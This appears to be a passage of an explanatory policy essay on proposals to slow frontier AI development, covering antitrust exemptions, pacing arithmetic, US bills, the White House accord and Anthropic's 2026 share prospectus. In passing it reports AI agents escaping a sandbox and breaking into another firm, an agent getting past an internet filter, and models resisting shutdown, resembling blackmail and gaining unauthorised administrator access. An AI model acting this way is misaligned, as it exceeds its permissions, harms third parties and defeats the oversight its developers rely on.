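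The proposal also predates Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg's unnamed source likewise said in September that the proposal had become part of the bill. Congress had not finished the bill at the start of December, so the exemption was not yet law, and it was unclear whether the final text would include it. By then, lawmakers were mainly arguing over whether to add restrictions on chip exports.

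Antitrust officials were hostile to a broader exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry, which he said "sure sounds like moat digging". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

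Ferguson's objection applies better to a request for new rules than to a request for an exemption. If the leading companies slow down while others remain free to go at full speed, the leaders become easier to catch. Slowing down protects them only if a rule also slows their challengers.

Officials from both parties have been sceptical of special treatment for AI. Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, said in 2023 that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In December 2024 her agency and the Justice Department, where Jonathan Kanter led the antitrust division, withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Companies now have less guidance on what they may discuss with each other.

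Some researchers therefore want clearer guidance instead of a broad exemption. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that the two agencies restore and update their guidelines, and state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Another Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had already asked for such guidance, so the request predates the months before its share listing.

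Guidance would help companies share test results and methods. It would do less for an agreement on pace, because guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where there is nobody to ask for a waiver, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

### When slowing down profits the leaders

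Suppose the leading companies are four months ahead of a rival, measured by how much progress everyone makes in a month at full speed. The leaders then work at half speed for a year while the rival continues as before. The leaders' final lead is

4 + (0.5 × 12) − (1 × 12) = −2 months

So they end up two months behind. The rival draws level after eight months. The result changes if the same limit binds the rival, or if the rival makes progress mainly by copying the leaders:

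| The rival | Rival's progress in the year | Leaders' final lead |
|---|---|---|
| works independently at full speed | 12 months | −2 months |
| has to slow down by half as well | 6 months | 4 months |
| can only copy, and stays at least one month behind | at most 9 months | at least 1 month |

If the limit binds everyone, the leaders do even better than the table suggests. A rival that needed four months to reach their current position needs eight at half speed. The leaders can also sell their existing models for longer and spend less on training new ones. But a leader that slows down alone loses its lead to any rival that can make progress without it.

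A slowdown among American companies profits the leaders mainly if all of them slow down. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has also called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. Someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would favor such regulation, since a voluntary pact fails if one company stays out, but a company in the lead would also favor it for commercial reasons. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race when Amodei made his call.

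An American law or pact can't slow Chinese developers directly. Each month the Americans delay shortens their lead over an independent competitor by a month, however they spread out the delay. The extra year that Amodei hoped for would erase a 12-month lead and turn a 6-month lead into a 6-month deficit. Two extra years would put the Americans 12 to 18 months behind.

His claim that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice America's lead therefore depends on his other proposals. For example, if chip controls cut Chinese progress to three quarters of full speed, and the Americans gain their extra year by working at half speed for two years, the Americans progress by 12 months and the Chinese by 18. The American lead then shrinks by 6 months, instead of the 12 it would lose without the controls. Measures against distillation would help further if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying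 American models, which is uncertain. The same measures would also protect Anthropic's sales against cheaper competitors.

Open-weight models make a slowdown less profitable. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models, and nobody can recall them. If American companies stopped advancing, customers would have more time to switch to a free model that had become nearly as good. Axios reports that companies and policymakers feared this when they considered slowing down alone, because China's open-weight models were catching up.

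The example assumes that everyone progresses at a steady speed. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a leader that keeps going might widen its lead over its rivals, and it would then lose much more by slowing down than the table shows.

### Cartel, moat and dependent evaluators

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has called this kind of cooperation a "safety cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), from the same movement, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The worry about a cartel is justified where companies would set limits among themselves, because they might agree on limits that protect profits and do little for safety. It applies less to limits that a public agency sets and explains.

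Il Foglio's article on the "cartel" describes the embedded evaluators as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The article cites Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", in which those who profit from a regulation and those who support it on moral grounds back the same rule, and argues that Anthropic plays both roles. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), published a day earlier, had treated the evaluators as a costly signal, because they cost money, threaten trade secrets and limit managers' freedom. It saw the attempt to bind competitors in the second and third steps instead.

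Both readings are possible, but the evaluators don't seem to burden rivals much more than they burden Anthropic. OpenAI accepted them within hours and should face a similar burden. The burden would be heavier for a company with fewer staff or less revenue.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI developer Cohere, said that calls for safety from the leading laboratories could keep them ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in fewer rules, and Amodei may have one in more.

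How much a law would protect established developers from competition depends on whom it covers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt a small start-up but not a challenger with a research budget of $2 billion.

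Il Foglio also asks whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured sandbox requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. It suggests certified containment, fewer permissions for agents, rapid reporting of incidents, and full liability for negligent releases. These measures would be cheaper and would restrict competition less, so they are a good reply to Amodei's argument from the Hugging Face attack. They don't address his fear that, with recursive self-improvement, people won't have time to understand a model before it helps to build the next one.

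Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's opinion article *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, used to run. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even if true, the funding claim is weak evidence of bias, since a donor's former head has no obvious way to punish METR for criticising his new employer. But METR's best-known investigation was of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, so that investigation doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic.

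The same article claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, that is a more serious problem than METR's donors, because Accenture would risk losing the contract by reporting something embarrassing. The pooled or government funding that Anthropic suggested in June would reduce this problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the companies' talk weakens political will, which is nearly the opposite of the cartel charge. If he is right, legislators should have become less ambitious after the companies made their promises. The main House bill on frontier safety became stricter in November, which counts against him. But the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, so the change in the bill doesn't show what effect the promises would have had without that win.

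### Promises compared with costly acts

In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from slowing down by removing from its safety policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The pacing example shows why a company might make that change, since pausing with a small lead lets a competitor take the lead. But Anthropic also gave up an obligation it could have kept alone, and seven months later it proposed one that depends partly on others. Amodei says he changed his mind because of what happened over the summer, and the dates are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

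OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent got past an internet filter during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

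OpenAI gave up far more through these acts than through an endorsement on X. They are still ambiguous evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about money would also have reasons to stop after its agents had attacked another firm. It would fear lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its permissions. The pauses show that OpenAI considered its control over the models inadequate, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would slow down if nothing had gone wrong.

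Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is more informative in that respect, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. The company also began waiting until 14 days after training before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on stronger models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

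If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, a complete six-week stop would have erased nearly half of Anthropic's lead. The actual loss was smaller because other research continued. Meanwhile, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and when it will. The delay was also not new, since the company had disclosed it to investors in October. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that the company's products kept appearing on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. An embedded evaluator could settle the dates if Anthropic gave it access to the training plans and let it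 publish them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. Visiting auditors do not necessarily have the workplace and system access of an embedded evaluator, so this was at most a partial success for his first step. The accord did not include the limits on pace he wanted. Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier, and Amodei's second step made no progress in the White House. His third step made a little progress, since the United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for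 reporting AI incidents.

The essay may have affected the accord's timing, but the administration had been working on something similar for months. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 1 July the White House was in advanced talks with companies about voluntary standards, and later that month it was considering an industry-backed watchdog to vet models. All of this happened before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

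### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had also proposed AI bills before the essay appeared. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced one on testing models before release, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to let the Commerce Secretary have new models tested before release. OpenAI supported that effort.

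The FRONTIER Act was more detailed than most of these bills. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require developers of the most capable systems to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The original version would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That would have suited companies that want a single national standard, but it could have weakened protection in states with stricter rules.

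Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it would set a national minimum and generally leave states free to enforce laws that protect people at least as well. The revision also added disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

Eleven days later, Amodei asked Congress for much the same in his second essay. He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he set out five principles:

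- risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release;
- mandatory testing and audits;
- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help to improve the next generation;
- power for the authorities to stop a model that doesn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities.

The November essay can't have caused Trahan's revision, though the September one may have drawn her attention to recursive self-improvement, and companies may have spoken to her privately. The waiting period is the proposal that most directly limits pace. Its effect on competition would depend on which models it covered. If it applied only to models better than any existing one, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it kept going, so it would be a strange rule for a leader to seek for its own protection. If it applied to every model near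 the frontier, it would help preserve the leader's position.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed people's, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It is unclear how a regulator would measure such a limit, whereas anyone with access to a company's records can check a 60-day period.

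None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes to the FRONTIER Act and that Trahan might go ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a group to write and promote AI bills. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Trump, who could veto anything they passed, still opposed a slowdown.

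## Warnings to investors: Anthropic's share listing in 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before Dario Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development. Before the sale, on 26 October 2026, it published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential investors. The prospectus lists far more dangers than Amodei's essays do.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

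Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to "risk factors", the things that could make the shares lose value. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them for its June listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's prospectus.

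The length of a company's list of risks is, alone, poor evidence of unusual danger. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words to list its risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

Anthropic tells investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator privileges and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic also warns about its growing reliance on Claude, which writes much of its code and does some of its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine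 the work meant to detect misalignment.

The filing's passage about extinction is more cautious than the headlines it produced. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic does not say there whether it shares the concern. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

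### What a risk factor does in law

American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the material risks of buying them. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) misstates a material fact or omits one it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

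Such claims can be enormous. Suppose Anthropic had concealed a serious accident, the news came out after the listing, and the share price fell from the offer price of $83 to $60 as a result. If the original buyers still held all 980 million shares, they could claim

($83 − $60) × 980 million ≈ $22.5 billion

An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison, so lawyers have good reason to include nearly anything that might go wrong.

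Warnings can also protect a company from legal claims over its optimistic forecasts. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, American courts can dismiss a claim over a failed forecast if the company printed specific warnings alongside it. A 1995 federal law offers similar protection but excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the courts' doctrine for its prospectus.

Vague or outdated warnings give companies less protection from investor lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had allegedly described security failures as only a future possibility after it had found one. This may explain why Anthropic begins its first risk factor by stating that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

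A warning in a prospectus therefore has a different function from one in an essay. Amodei wrote his September essay to persuade governments and competitors to act. In a risk factor, the company informs buyers of what could hurt their investment, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

The State of AI, a website, predicted in September that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They did so in much of the listing document. For example, Anthropic writes that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It says this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business".

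Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers only AI's risks to shareholders. He and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, and he notes that the prospectus never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who rely on AI too much. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to everyone else. That seems a better remedy than a longer prospectus, because securities law exists to protect investors.

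The legal setting also makes the extinction passage nearly useless as evidence that Anthropic believes the warning, because a company afraid of lawsuits would print it whether or not it believed it. Amodei's earlier statements made the passage even harder to leave out. Without it, an investor who lost money could have quoted the chief executive's own estimate and asked why the company had not told buyers about it.

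The factual disclosures are more informative than the warnings, because Anthropic could be liable if the disclosures were false. Anthropic disclosed in a draft that leaked in September that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. An outsider could hardly have learned this figure from an essay. In 2024, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors had asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because that week may not be typical and safety research may need more people and less computing than other research.

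### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list many risks that never materialise, so the warning doesn't show that these views have harmed Anthropic. Its dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of harm.

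Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk" to national security. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic. According to Nolan, it ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

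The direct loss is small because government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $330 million. The indirect loss could be larger, because firms that sell to the Pentagon may avoid a supplier it has called a risk. Anthropic told investors that even if it wins in court, customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

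Anthropic suffered this loss for refusing certain uses of its models, not for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The case is still relevant to the charge that the company only talks, since it kept to its conditions when the government threatened to punish it. Doing so risked more than publishing an essay and is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity, though it mainly shows how seriously Anthropic takes surveillance and autonomous weapons.

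The export controls were closer to the subject of Anthropic's warnings. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans. The department later lifted the restrictions. Officials may have been reacting to the models' capabilities rather than to Anthropic's statements about them, but a company that describes its models as dangerous can't easily object to government restrictions on them.

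The warnings may also hurt Anthropic in court. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that has published years of warnings will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

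Some investors might also have stayed away. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that small investors had "every reason to question" Anthropic's path, because misbehaving models could keep the company from growing.

These costs contradict the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which warnings only benefit the company. Whether the warnings hurt the company overall also depends on what it gained from them.

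### Safety as a selling point

Amodei has long claimed that safety attracts customers. In December 2025 he argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In its prospectus, Anthropic calls building reliable and secure AI a collective responsibility and expects that "the market will reward it", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. But the company also told investors that it was unclear how much money its safety spending would bring in.

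Amodei's argument is about safe products, which a company can make without mentioning extinction. A bank benefits if Claude follows instructions, whatever Anthropic's chief executive believes about the next decade. Warnings could help by persuading the bank that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than its competitors do, but it is unknown how many customers think this way. Much of the revenue comes from customers who use the models to write software, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Programmers can quickly tell whether a coding tool works, which is a simpler explanation for the growth.

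The warnings probably also help Anthropic to recruit researchers who worry about safety, though such staff can turn against the company, as Coxon did.

### The listing of 19 November

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Investors ordered about six times the number of shares in the public offering, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). About half the institutions that wanted shares got none, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports.

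Trading opened at $111.50, and the shares closed at $97.17. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares it had promised to staff and others. The seven founders together owned about 10 percent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have made non-binding pledges to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would leave them with about $30 billion in total.

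### Did the warnings raise the valuation?

Investors who hear a warning may expect capable models or protective rules, but they may also expect lawsuits, a slowdown or a hostile government. The effects of these expectations on the share price could easily cancel out.

The estimates of Anthropic's value changed a great deal within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Other news |
|---|---|---|
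| May | $965 billion | private funding round |
| Early October | up to $2 trillion | draft prospectus had just leaked |
| Later in October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | company briefing on its finances; public prospectus |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent in a day |
| 18 November, at the offer price | about $1.5 trillion | orders for six times the shares available |
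| 19 November, at the close | about $1.75 trillion | main American indexes fell about 2 percent |

The last two values include shares promised to staff, and the earlier estimates may not, so small differences mean little. The extinction passage was already in the leaked draft. A few days later, some investors still thought the company might be worth $2 trillion, which suggests that the passage didn't frighten many of them. The later fall in the estimates is poor evidence that the public prospectus frightened investors, since they also had new financial figures to consider and technology shares were falling.

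A comparison with OpenAI gives no sign of a premium for Anthropic's reputation for caution. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so the offer price valued the company at about 22 times its annualized revenue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its yearly revenue of $50 billion. It expected revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, which would lower the multiple to 18. Anthropic's multiple is between those two figures. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources and multiples also depend on growth and costs. OpenAI's leaders have warned about AI too, so if warnings raise valuations, they could have raised both companies' valuations.

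SpaceX is a slightly better comparison in that respect, because its prospectus had far fewer pages on risk. Investors still valued it at $1.77 trillion in June, so a company didn't need 93 pages of warnings to attract them. But SpaceX also launches rockets and satellites, which limits the comparison.

A researcher could use an event study, which checks whether a share moved more than the market explains, to measure how investors reacted to Amodei's essay of 12 September. Anthropic had no listed shares, so the researcher would have to use those of a company that owned part of it, such as Google or Amazon. The essay came out on a Saturday, so the study would use share prices from the following Monday. By then investors had also read the replies from Altman and Musk, and Coxon had resigned only a few days earlier, so the essay might not be the cause of any unusual price change.

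Such a substitute would have to be far more sensitive than it is. Suppose the owner is worth $4 trillion and has 10 percent of Anthropic, which is worth $1.5 trillion. If the essay raised Anthropic's value by 5 percent, the owner would gain

0.10 × 0.05 × $1.5 trillion = $7.5 billion

This is about 0.19 percent of the owner's value. If the owner's shares typically move by 1.5 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a gain has to reach about 3 percent to stand out from ordinary days. Anthropic's value would have to rise by 80 percent overnight to produce a gain that large. Google also develops its own models, so a proposed slowdown could affect its shares regardless of its stake in Anthropic.

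The first day of trading doesn't show how the prospectus's warnings affected Anthropic's share price. The shares rose by 17 percent while the Nasdaq Composite index fell by more than 2 percent, so they beat the market by about 19 percentage points. But the company and its banks had set the offer price the evening before, after investors had read the prospectus, so that price could already reflect the warnings. No new warning came out on the first day. New shares often rise on their first day because banks set the offer price low enough to attract buyers. Scarcity probably contributed as well, since the 980 million shares on offer were only about 7.5 percent of those outstanding, and no other listed company mainly developed frontier models.

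Anthropic was already listed when Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, so researchers could study the warning's effect on the company's own shares. But the shares had closed on only six trading days before then, giving five daily returns, and event studies usually estimate a share's normal behaviour from a hundred or more. Later warnings will be easier to study, although other events will also move the share price. The research firm PitchBook expects a weak 2027, when early shareholders become free to sell in stages around the company's first earnings reports.

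Before the listing, PitchBook estimated that the shares were worth $79 each, $4 less than the offer price. If that estimate is right, warnings and any other factors can explain only the $4 difference. But the warnings may have affected the estimate itself, because analysts may expect fast growth partly because Anthropic's leaders keep describing how powerful AI will become. Warnings may have inflated the valuation, but this is unproven, and revenue that grew thirteenfold in a year is an obvious reason for a high price.

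### What Anthropic's governance can enforce

Some critics say Anthropic's commitment to safety doesn't stop it from doing anything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that AI safety advocates published an open letter in the week of the listing against the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build such AI, because Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. He concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay to its next model is a modest exception.

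At the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The company's share structure protects its leaders from shareholder pressure. The seven founders jointly own a single "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. Any four founders can decide how to vote the share, and each founder can sell or give away up to 98 percent of the shares they held at the listing without losing a say in that decision. Anthropic warns other shareholders that they may find it hard to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

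The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, holds shares that carry no right to profits but let it elect directors who will form a majority of the board. In principle, a board can dismiss a chief executive or stop a release. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It might intervene if the founders became reckless, but they could resist with the employees' support.

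Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The law lets them give up profit for safety but would rarely force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. Someone harmed by a model could not bring such a suit without owning enough shares. Courts also defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

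Securities law gives outsiders a stronger claim, but only against misleading statements. If Anthropic falsely told investors that evaluators had full access to its systems, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would have little to sue over if the company ended that access and promptly said so. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it could drop its other safety promises the same way.
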